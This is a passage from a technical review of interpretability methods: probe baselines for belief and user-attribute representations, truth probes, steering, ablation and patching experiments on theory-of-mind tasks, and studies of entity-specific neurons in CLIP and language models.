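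The restricted information can be something other than text. For the Othello network, Garg used a record of who placed each disc, ignoring later flips. This record gives the right state for 80% of squares. A linear probe for black and white discs managed only 74%, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network represents anything beyond where the players put their discs. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" has near-perfect accuracy, well above its floor of 81%.

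Headroom can disappear in two ways. In Sally's story, let the target be where Sally thinks the marble is, and let O be where it really is. If she watches the move in almost every story, her belief nearly always matches O, and the floor rises to meet the ceiling. If the stories leave it unclear whether she watched, even the full text doesn't settle what she believes, and the ceiling falls towards the floor. In both cases, even an excellent representation of Sally's belief couldn't show up in the network's probe score.

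A score may therefore fall because of the data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task simple enough for the floor and ceiling to be computed exactly. On a new kind of data, the score for one target fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of the gap between floor and ceiling as before (78% and then 82%). Bortoletto and colleagues also found a drop when they put random tokens before the statement, but those tokens removed no information from the story. The ceiling therefore stayed the same, and the activations did become less informative to the probe.

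For language models the measure is only approximate. In principle, the text already contains all the information about the target that the activations can hold. So the floor measures only what fairly simple classifiers can learn about the target from the probe's own training examples, and better classifiers would raise it. The ceiling is usually unknown, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only make the probe look worse. When the headroom is tiny, the normalised score becomes erratic. For the user attributes it ranges from −0.24 to 0.27 among the probes on the added sentence, and Garg sensibly compares the raw scores instead.

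A floor, meaning an estimate of how much of a probe's result surface differences could explain, also has sampling error. Braun subtracted a floor from a probe's results, then re-estimated it with different random splits of the data. The floor varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance distribution that Braun was testing against. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

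### Truth probes under the same test

Garg doesn't re-test any belief probes. The closest case is the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted in 2023 to language models' activations on true and false statements. When the training and test statements come from the same dataset, a classifier that uses only the wording scores close to chance on most of the datasets. It scores 0.97 to 0.99 on the two datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. There, it can learn that a statement is usually true if it begins with a high number followed by "is larger than".

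Testing on a different dataset from the one used for fitting is more informative, because most wording cues don't carry over:

| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger-than and smaller-than statements | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Statements about cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
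| Plain statements about cities | The same statements, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger-than statements | Smaller-than statements | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes detect something other than wording. A probe fitted on comparisons of numbers has no obvious way to classify translations from Spanish based on familiar words.

In the last two rows, the cue reverses between fitting and testing. A high first number makes a larger-than statement likely to be true and a smaller-than statement likely to be false, so the word classifier gets every test statement wrong. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model gets 93% of them wrong, as expected if it had learned the same cue. The probes that transferred well were fitted on both directions of the comparison, or on both plain and negated statements. The stories used to fit a belief probe should likewise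 pair each word that might act as a cue with each label.

A baseline from a word classifier would be especially useful for the reader's label in BigToM, where the classifier might well learn to accept whichever statement sounds bad.

### Taking the wording away

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), a single-author preprint, combines most of these controls in one experiment. The property is whether somebody sharing a thing they have made wants recognition or an evaluation. Each message starts with a phrase that conveys the wish ("I'm proud of this one" or "Be blunt") and ends with text that is the same in both versions, such as a statement that here is the birdhouse and it works now. The experiment uses 60 objects and eight phrasings of each wish.

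Kwon recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct just before it would begin its reply. The probe was fitted on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on the eighth, with each pair taking its turn as the test. A bag-of-words classifier went through the same procedure, and ten runs with shuffled labels showed how high a score could get by chance:

| Layer | Probe | Best score with shuffled labels | Words alone |
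|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 18 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The words of seven phrasings don't help classify the eighth, but the probe classifies every message correctly at layer 24. It also scored 1.00 at its best layer in five other models, drawn from Qwen and three other families, compared with 0.46 for words alone. The probe scored 0.99 on versions of two models without instruction tuning, so the information doesn't depend on training to be an assistant.

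For comparison, Kwon also ran a version designed so that the wording revealed the label, and the probe scored 1.00 at every layer tested, including layer 6. This gives some support to Chen and colleagues' argument about depth, since information from an obvious cue evidently reaches the end of the text by an early layer. But Chen and colleagues used long conversations with many scattered cues, and a model may need more layers to gather those than to find one phrase in a short message.

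In the main experiment, only the messages asking for evaluation contained an instruction, so the probe might have been detecting the instruction. Kwon therefore wrote versions in which both kinds of sender make a request, either to celebrate with them or to be blunt. The probe's best scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 across four models, compared with 0.69 for words alone.

These controls are better at ruling out reliance on particular words than reliance on kinds of words. A bag-of-words classifier treats "flaws" and "criticism" as unrelated, but a language model's activations for them are likely to be similar. The probe could therefore succeed on a new phrasing by detecting the general vocabulary of criticism, even if the model doesn't represent what the sender wants. A classifier given averaged word embeddings, which place words of similar meaning close together, would be a stronger baseline.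 The 120 messages are also built from only 16 phrasings, so for testing the effect of wording they are closer to 16 examples.

### When the sender doesn't say what they want

An experiment with unstated wishes partly answers the objection about vocabulary. The sender mentions only a circumstance, such as that the object is a birthday present for their mother or is going into their portfolio. The probe scored 0.87 to 0.95 across the six models. But using the words alone gave a score of 0.65, so the circumstances were partly recognisable from their vocabulary. The probe's lead over words alone was also smaller than when senders stated their wishes.

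Messages about presents for mothers also sound warmer than messages about portfolios, so the probe might have been detecting warmth. To check, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each wish, fitted the probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. Accuracy was 0.83 in Qwen-3B but only 0.63 in Llama-8B, where chance is 0.50. Fitting on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 0.75 to 0.80. The directions for wish and warmth were also nearly perpendicular. Warmth evidently doesn't explain the whole result, but the 0.63 suggests that the direction found in warm messages works poorly on neutral ones, at least in Llama-8B.

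Another test was whether the probe could tell if someone describing a difficulty wanted support or practical help. The probe scored 0.71 to 0.86, well below 1.00, and a classifier using only the words scored 0.57. This is probably the study's best evidence about inferred wishes, because the sender never states the wish and the word classifier does only slightly better than chance.

With a direction for recognition added to its activations, Qwen-3B gave no unrequested feedback in 98% of its replies to recognition messages, up from 65% without it. This steering had a clear effect in only three of the six models. For support versus help, random directions changed the replies as much as the learned direction did.

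### Using the model's own answers as labels

Chen and colleagues' labels recorded the attributes the imaginary user was supposed to have. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's own judgments about the user, which may differ. After each conversation, the model answers multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes, including the user's income, mood and intentions. Its answers, averaged over several wordings and orders of the options, become the labels.

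The texts are also less artificial. About 27,000 are real conversations between people and chatbots, and another 31,000 are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each text, the method compresses an activation to 128 numbers, so that a copy of the model that hasn't seen the text will give the same answers as the original when those numbers are added to it.

Holmov and colleagues compared their approach with probes fitted on explicit cues, such as "I don't have much money" placed in front of an unrelated task. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every category equal weight. Chance was about 0.34. Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the scores were:

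| Probe fitted on | Tested on explicit cues | Tested on natural texts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural texts, full activations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Natural texts, 128 numbers | 0.52–0.70 | 0.66–0.68 |

So a probe can be almost perfect on explicitly stated attributes and nearly useless on inferred ones. Some of the drop may come from the labels, which are based on the cue for stated attributes and on the model's answer for inferred ones. Still, a probe that had found a general representation of the user's income or mood should have done much better than 0.43.

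Even with labels of this kind, a probe may be reading only wording, because a classifier that sees only the text may also be able to predict how the model will answer. The mixture of sources makes this more likely, since prompts written to defeat safety training don't read like ordinary chats. Their style alone may predict whether the model calls a user benign or adversarial. Holmov and colleagues compare their probes with probes fitted to random vectors but report no classifier trained on the words, so it is unclear how much of the 0.70 to 0.72 the text alone could account for.

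## Does the model use the belief that a probe reads?

In simple stories, some language models rely on activations that record who did or saw what. It is less certain that they rely on the particular directions that belief probes find. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model is running, usually in one of three ways, and check whether its answers change.

Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation:

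x′ = x + ασθ

Here x is the activation, θ is the direction (often taken from a probe's weights), σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. In the milk story, a researcher could push the activations towards "Noor is mistaken" and see whether the model then answers that she expects oat milk. If it does, changing the activation along θ is enough to change the answer. But the model may not normally rely on θ, because a large push can create activations that no story would produce. Pushing equally hard in a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone.

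Ablation removes a direction instead:

x′ = x − (x·w)w

The direction w has length 1, so x·w is the activation's component along w, and the subtraction sets that component to zero. Ablation is meant to test necessity, meaning whether the model fails without the information.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher might save an activation from the story in which Noor sees the swap, then insert it at the same layer and token while the model processes the story in which she misses it. If the answer changes from oat milk to almond milk, something in the copied activation was enough to change it. Patching is less artificial than steering because the model itself produced the activation. But the copy includes everything that differs between the two runs, so the interpretation depends on how the researcher chose the stories.

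### Steering Mistral and DeepSeek

Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral and DeepSeek along the directions that their belief probes had found. In Mistral, they changed the 16 attention heads with the most accurate probes, at each step of generating the answer. The models had to choose between two statements of what a character believes. The "both" columns give the share of scenarios in which the model got the true-belief and the false-belief version right:

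| Direction added | Mistral, true belief | Mistral, false belief | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, true belief | DeepSeek, false belief | DeepSeek, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Protagonist's label true | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Reader's label false | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
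| Joint | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The joint direction comes from the probe that predicts both labels at once, and it points towards false statements that the protagonist believes. In Mistral, it doubled accuracy on false beliefs, while a random direction had almost no effect. In DeepSeek, it raised false-belief accuracy even higher, but the share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right barely changed and was slightly lower than with a random direction.

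The plain protagonist direction did nothing useful in Mistral, although it came from the probes for the property the questions test. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's strong representation of the facts may have overpowered it. Another possible reason is that this direction only favours "the protagonist believes this statement", which doesn't indicate which of the two statements to choose. The joint direction does indicate one, because a false statement that the protagonist believes always describes the outdated state of the world.

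That also explains why true-belief accuracy fell. Only one of the four combinations in the milk story fits the joint direction, the one in which Noor misses the swap and the statement mentions oat milk. Steering towards it could make the model treat every character as mistaken. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the fall to more answers in an invalid format. They also chose the strength and the number of heads by searching over many settings, which inflates the result if they used the same questions for the search and the final score.

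### Better reasoning, or a different default answer?

The published figures allow a check on whether steering merely changed which answer the models prefer. If Mistral gets 95% of the true-belief versions right and both versions right in 31% of scenarios, then in the other 64% it gets only the true-belief version right. The same subtraction gives the rest:

| Model | Both right | Only true belief right | Only false belief right | Neither right |
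|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unsteered | 31% | 64% | 2% | 3% |
| Mistral, joint direction | 58% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| DeepSeek, unsteered | 37% | 36% | 10% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, joint direction | 38% | 25% | 36% | 1% |

A model that always gives the current state of the world gets only the true-belief version right, and one that always gives the outdated state gets only the false-belief version right. DeepSeek mostly seems to have moved towards giving the outdated state. Mistral's change was more useful, because in about a quarter of scenarios it went from getting only the true-belief version right to getting both right.

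A model can get both versions right only if its answers depend on whether the character noticed the change. The steering vector is the same in both versions, so it can't supply that information. Mistral must already have had it in those scenarios, and steering probably weakened a bias toward the current state that had kept that information from affecting the answer. This is decent evidence that Mistral can use information about what a character saw, but it doesn't show that steering improved its reasoning.

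Some of the gain from steering comes from correcting answers in which Mistral stated the right belief but chose the wrong letter. Zhu and colleagues list 33 false-belief questions, out of 100, that Mistral got right only after steering. In one, a cat crushes the tomatoes of a chef called Juan, who doesn't notice. Without steering, Mistral chose option b, that Juan believes the tomatoes are crushed, but wrote beside the letter that he believes they are ripe. At least two other answers on the list have the same fault.

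The joint direction also had some effect on other tasks. Zhu and colleagues applied the directions found with belief questions while the model predicted a character's actions or inferred a belief from an action. The share of scenarios in which Mistral got both versions right rose from 0.26 to 0.33 for actions and from 0.16 to 0.22 for inferred beliefs, but its true-belief accuracy on the inferred-belief task fell from 0.91 to 0.73. DeepSeek improved on actions (0.31 to 0.37) but not on inferred beliefs (0.29 to 0.28).

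Steering Mistral with directions from BigToM raised its false-belief accuracy on ToMi from 63.8% to 71.0%, compared with 63.3% for a random direction. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed (57.5% to 57.7%), so the steering didn't damage the model in general. These results make it unlikely that the directions work only on one question format. They don't rule out a general preference for the outdated state, which would improve false-belief accuracy on all of these tasks.

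### Steering judgments of responsibility and blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter controls. In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike through a platoon leader and a soldier. The general doesn't know that workers are inside the target building, but the other two do. The model rates each person's responsibility or blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high".

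Yu and colleagues fitted probes for five factors that psychologists consider important in such judgments:

- intention (whether the person acted deliberately)
- voluntariness
- foreknowledge
- controllability (whether the person could have prevented the harm)
- obligation

The researchers removed the part of each direction that overlapped with the other four, then steered the model along what remained just before it gave its rating. They compared this rating with the ratings the model gave without steering, with steering in a random direction, and with steering in a direction from a probe fitted on shuffled labels. A learned direction passed if it moved the rating the expected way on significantly more than half of the questions in all three comparisons.

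Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the model's depth. Results for the other factors depended on the model and the task, and controllability passed least often. At 60% depth, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, task and factor passed, compared with six at 20% depth and nine at the last layer.

These controls show that the directions have effects that neither an arbitrary push nor the fitting procedure alone produces. They are weaker evidence that the model uses a representation of intention. Yu and colleagues predicted that strengthening any of the five factors would raise the rating, so a direction that simply meant "blame this person more" would also pass. The probe could plausibly find such a direction, because people who act deliberately usually get more blame and the model is about to give its rating when the probe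 is applied. Removing each direction's overlap with one fitted to the ratings themselves would be a useful further control.

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) also call their method steering, but it trains the model. They take activations from a model reading a negotiation and insert them into a second copy of the model, which answers questions about what each negotiator believes, wants and intends. They then adjust the first copy's early layers until the second copy answers correctly. Human judges scored how well Llama-3-8B's replies took account of the other person's mind, and the score rose from 0.165 to 0.485 with this training.

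That is a practical gain, but it isn't good evidence about what the original model used, because the training supplied the correct mental states as labels. The comparisons with other ways of prompting and training can't settle that question either. Li and colleagues also conclude that early layers hold most of the information about mental states. In Llama-3, the second copy identified one negotiator's desires 37% of the time from layer 0 and 2% from layer 24. But activations at layer 0 have undergone almost no processing, so the second copy was probably recovering the conversation from them and inferring the desires itself.

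### How a model looks up what a character believes

Patching can show the steps by which a model reaches its answer, as well as whether a direction affects that answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) uses it this way, mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The test stories resemble this one: Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains?

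According to Prakash and colleagues, the model keeps track of the story with internal tags that record order of appearance:

1. In layers 20–34, the activations at "Bob" and "bottle" carry tags for the first character and the first object. Those at "Carla" and "cup" carry tags for the second.
2. In layers 33–38, the activation at "beer" carries copies of the tags for Bob and the bottle, plus a tag marking beer as the first drink. The activation at "coffee" carries the corresponding tags for Carla, the cup and the second drink. This binds each character, object and drink together.
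3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their tags pass to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them with the tags stored at "coffee" and brings back the tag for the second drink.
4. The last token carries this tag through layers 34–52. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses it to find the second drink and copies over "coffee" itself.

Steps 3 and 4 are examples of what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model puts one copy of a tag next to information it might need, and another copy at a later token. Attention at the later token finds the matching copy and retrieves the information beside it. This works well for a story when the question comes at the end, because the model doesn't have to prepare an answer to every possible question.

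The best evidence is for step 4. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They ran both stories with the same question, then copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the first. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, so by then the activation contains the drink itself. Copying it in layers 34–52 changed the answer to "beer", which was not the right answer in either run. A tag for the first drink explains this, because the first drink is tea in the second story and beer in the original.

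To test the binding in step 2, they swapped the order of the two sentences and kept everything else the same. This made beer the second drink, so its activation carried the second set of tags. They then copied each drink's activation onto the same word in the original run, which gave "beer" the tags that had belonged to "coffee". The question still led to the second set of tags, so the model answered "beer". The effect was strongest in layers 33–38.

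For step 1, Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations at the characters and objects with those from a story with the order reversed. This alone should not change the answer, because the tags stored at the drinks and the tags taken from the question both change and still match. So they also held the activations at the drinks fixed, which stopped the tags from matching. As predicted, the model then gave the other character's drink when they replaced the activations in layers 20–34. The answer didn't change in this way when they left the activations at the drinks free to change.

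These experiments only cover what characters know from their own actions. If someone asks what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown", unless the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model then creates another tag at the sentence about who can see whom, and that later tokens use this tag to retrieve information about the person observed.

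They tested this by taking activations from a story in which the character could see and copying them into a story in which the character couldn't. Copying the activations for the sentence about visibility in layers 10–23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying those for the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither worked alone, but copying both together did. This is consistent with the two places carrying matching tags that the model connects between layers 24 and 31. The model may then retrieve the observed character's order tag, but stories with only two characters can't settle this.

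This is stronger evidence than Zhu and colleagues' steering results that the model uses the information, because the proposed steps predicted specific wrong answers at specific layers. Prakash and colleagues also found evidence of the mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, but they tested only questions that the model answered correctly, so the steps may not describe what happens when it fails.

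It is also debatable how much of the mechanism concerns belief. Nobody in the restaurant has a false belief. Bob is right about the bottle and, unless he can see Carla, knows nothing about the cup. The prompt even states that characters form beliefs only through what they do or observe. The first four steps would work equally well for "What did Carla put in the cup?", which fits Steele and colleagues' finding that models use the same slot for beliefs and facts. The visibility tag is closer to theory of mind. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also generalises to BigToM, whose stories do contain false beliefs.

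The tags affect where to put a probe. In layers 34–52, an activation at the last token determines the answer, but a probe trained there to predict "coffee" could do badly if the order of the drinks varies.

### Deleting one direction may not delete the information

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that ablating a probe's direction fails as a test of whether a model needs a belief if the activations contain the information more than once.

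Suppose a property y appears twice in an activation, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can still read y from the second number. If the rest of the network uses the first number, the model's accuracy collapses even though the information is still there. Accuracy doesn't change if the network uses the second number, even though the model needs y. The change in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether y is necessary.

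Jiang found the same pattern in trained networks, which had to track something simple, such as how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested or whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. In a transformer trained on brackets, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy on the task by nearly a third, but a new probe fitted to the altered activations still read the depth perfectly. In a pretrained Mamba model (a design that does not use attention), removing one direction for the odd-or-even task reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model didn't use it.

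A better test is to fit a probe, remove its direction, fit another and continue until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher then deletes all these directions together while the model runs, and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues used this kind of erasure. In Jiang's two pretrained models, it reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with less than 3% for random directions. The Mamba model that had seemed not to use the information lost almost all its accuracy.

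In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, the probe was most accurate several layers after the one where ablation did the most damage. A researcher who uses probe accuracy to choose where to intervene may therefore choose the wrong layer.

Even this repeated erasure could mislead in the milk story. If a layer separately stores what Noor saw (s) and whether the statement is up to date (m), linear probes for her belief are already at chance. The procedure would stop before removing anything, and later layers could still combine s and m. Erasure can also remove too much, since directions that help predict what Noor believes may carry facts that the model needs to follow the story. Erasing random directions instead controls for the number removed but not for this overlap. An experimenter could check for it by testing whether the model still answers questions about what is really in the pitcher.

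### Readable information that steering cannot exploit

A failure to steer can be misleading, just as ablation can. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. The tasks included picking the right answer despite distracting cues. Linear probes could read the target property almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.99) after only 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

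Xun then steered the models along the probes' directions and measured how much this raised the correct answer's score relative to the best alternative. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect fell within the usual range for random directions. Steering lowered the relative score in four of the others and raised it in one. Among 48 comparisons, about one positive result beyond two standard deviations would occur by chance.

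Xun describes this as information becoming readable before it becomes causal. The claim that it becomes readable early is well supported, although a nearly perfect score so early in training may partly reflect the wording of the prompts. The claim that it later becomes causal is doubtful, because steering still didn't work reliably at the end of training. Yet the models' own answers improved. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.524, close to chance, to 0.909. That model had evidently learned to use information about the answer, but steering along the direction the probe reads didn't engage whatever process the model used.

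The strength of the push may have contributed. Xun's main measure used a push of fixed length, although the activations grew by up to 57 times along the probe's direction, whereas Zhu and colleagues scaled theirs to the normal variation in the activations. Xun reports that stronger pushes also had little effect within the range tested. The results did not settle Xun's two preregistered hypotheses about how the timing depends on model size and training.

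*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key and unlock a door. A nonlinear probe used the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning to predict how firmly the model favoured one move over the others. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning.

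Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the move by editing activations at those tokens. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal size. Replacing a small subspace with values from another run never produced the intended move. Replacing the whole activation at all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Editing the written reasoning was far more effective. When they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that move in 62.5% of cases where it had been most confident, and in every case where it had been least confident.

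Okcu and colleagues warn that the weak results show only that their edits failed to control the model's move, not that the model ignores the information. The probe read how decided the model was, whereas the edits tried to change what it decided, and a direction for one may carry little information about the other. The edits also changed only the last 12 tokens, so later layers could still read the original choice from the unedited earlier reasoning.

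## Do networks hold representations of particular people?

Some networks contain single neurons that respond mainly to one famous person and help to retrieve facts about them. It is much less clear whether these neurons represent a person or only a name linked to facts. The belief studies don't answer this question, because characters like Noor and Carla are invented, and a model has no information about them beyond the story.

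### Neurons for individuals in the brain and in CLIP

Neuroscientists have long argued about the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, however she appears. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, found something similar in eight patients with severe epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and these also recorded neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In each session, the patient looked at around 90 pictures of people, buildings, animals and objects.

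The electrodes picked up 993 units, each either one neuron or a few that the recording couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing. For 38 of those 51, the thing was a particular person. One unit fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not for other faces. Another responded to photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and to her written name. Only eight of the 132 units responded to both the pictures and the written name of the same thing.

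Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each person has their own neuron, partly because some units responded to two different people. They also found many responsive units using only 90 pictures, which would be unlikely if each neuron responded to only one of the thousands of things a patient could recognise. This suggests that each neuron responds to several things. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a later review, describes a concept as the joint activity of an assembly of cells. A person's picture and name activate different parts of the assembly, which then activate the rest.

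The best-known artificial counterpart is in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images from the internet with their text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's vision half that respond to photographs, drawings and written names of the same person or character. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model. They labelled about 650 images by hand, and more than 90% of those that activated the neuron most strongly were related to Trump.

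CLIP's Donald Trump neuron responded most strongly to Trump, but it also responded to Mike Pence, Steve Bannon and "Make America Great Again" hats. Goh and colleagues describe such neurons as a "landscape of person-associations" in which the person is the tallest peak. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. Pence's combination, for example, includes the Trump neuron.

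OpenAI's post *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP often recognises photographs of San Francisco, although the researchers could find no neuron for the city. So even if an auditor finds no neuron that responds to a person, the network may still hold information about them.

### Entity cells in a language model

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for meaningful neurons in language models with sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a few neurons or even one. They tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models, including some that many people share, such as the gender and occupation of people named in the text. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) instead looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or work.

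They chose 200 popular entities, wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. (A neuron here is a number inside the MLP that sets how strongly the MLP adds a particular vector to the activation.) Some neurons are generally more active than others, so they standardised each value using 399 generic prompts:

z = (activation − mean on generic prompts) / standard deviation on generic prompts

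They then ranked all the neurons in the model by a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The mean and standard deviation here cover only the prompts about one entity. Suppose three neurons have these values on four prompts about Obama:

| Neuron | z on the four prompts | Mean | Standard deviation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 2, 18, 2, 18 | 10 | 8 | 12.5 |
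| C | 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Neuron A ranks first because it activates strongly and consistently. Neuron B activates just as strongly on average, but its activation depends on the wording of the prompt. Neuron C is consistent but barely active.

The score doesn't measure whether a neuron also fires for other entities, so one that fired for every famous name could score well. It is also unreliable with few prompts, and Yona and colleagues say they used only two per entity. A weak neuron with values of 1.000 and 1.001 would score about 2,000, far above neuron A. In a model with around half a million neurons, a few such coincidences are likely. The ranking therefore only identifies candidates, and the evidence that they matter has to come from changing them.

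In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 (out of 28) for 99% of the entities, so entity cells evidently respond soon after the model receives the name. Zhu and colleagues' best belief probes, by contrast, were in Mistral's middle layers.

### Suppressing and activating the cells

Yona and colleagues suppressed a cell by multiplying its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 on their scale, while recall about Trump fell only to 0.996. Suppression selectively impaired recall for 131 of the 200 entities, and they call the cells for those entities trustworthy.

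They take this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall, but a factor of −3 reverses a cell's usual output and triples its strength, rather than just ablating the cell. That could disrupt recall even if the cell isn't necessary. The effect is still specific to the entity, since recall about Trump hardly changed.

The activation test is more impressive. The researchers replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activation at X to the average over many entities. Then they switched on the neuron for the missing entity, such as Obama, at that position. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On the 109 questions the model had answered correctly with the name present, it succeeded 63.3% of the time with the right neuron, 1.8% with another entity's neuron, and 1.8% with the average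 alone. Switching on one neuron nearly always worked as well as switching on several.

Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the result. But if a wrong cell succeeds 1.8% of the time at a given strength, it would succeed at least once in nine attempts at most about 17% of the time, so the choice of strength is unlikely to explain most of the effect. Scoring only the first token is a bigger concern, because a cell could raise the probability of words associated with Obama without retrieving the specific fact needed to answer the question.

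### Are people different from places and films?

The appendix breaks down the 131 trustworthy cells by type of entity:

| Type | Entities | Trustworthy cells | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 26 | 54% |
| Places | 82 | 56 | 68% |
| Organisations | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Other, mostly films and television | 64 | 45 | 70% |

People did somewhat worse than the rest, though with 48 of them the gap could be due to chance. The category is also loose, since it includes Thor, Krishna and King Arthur as well as bare names such as Peter, Paul and David. A prompt like "The origin of Peter" doesn't specify which Peter, so a cell that responds to it may represent a common first name.

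Some evidence suggests that the cells respond to more than spelling. Most variant spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell, as did "FBI" and its full name, and "Paris" written in several scripts. But the published list also contains pairs of different entities with the same cell: Troy and Helen of Troy, Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues recorded the activations at that word. Earlier words can matter too, since Mexico and New Mexico have different cells. Still, a cell shared by Helen of Troy and the city of Troy is a poor candidate for a representation of a person.

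The Obama cell may also respond to things that nobody tested. Entity cells are in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons respond to a large number of unrelated word sequences.

Of the other six models, only the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. It had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the suppression test. The newer Qwen3-8B also had candidates in early layers, but weaker evidence that they affect recall. Models from other families did worse:

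| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test | Of these, entities whose recall activation restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the last four models, different forms of a name led to the same cell only 30% to 50% of the time. Llama surely has information about most of these 200 entities, so it presumably stores or retrieves that information in a way that a search for single neurons misses.

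### Features for familiar names

A network can also represent whether it has any information about a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that do this in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got them all wrong.

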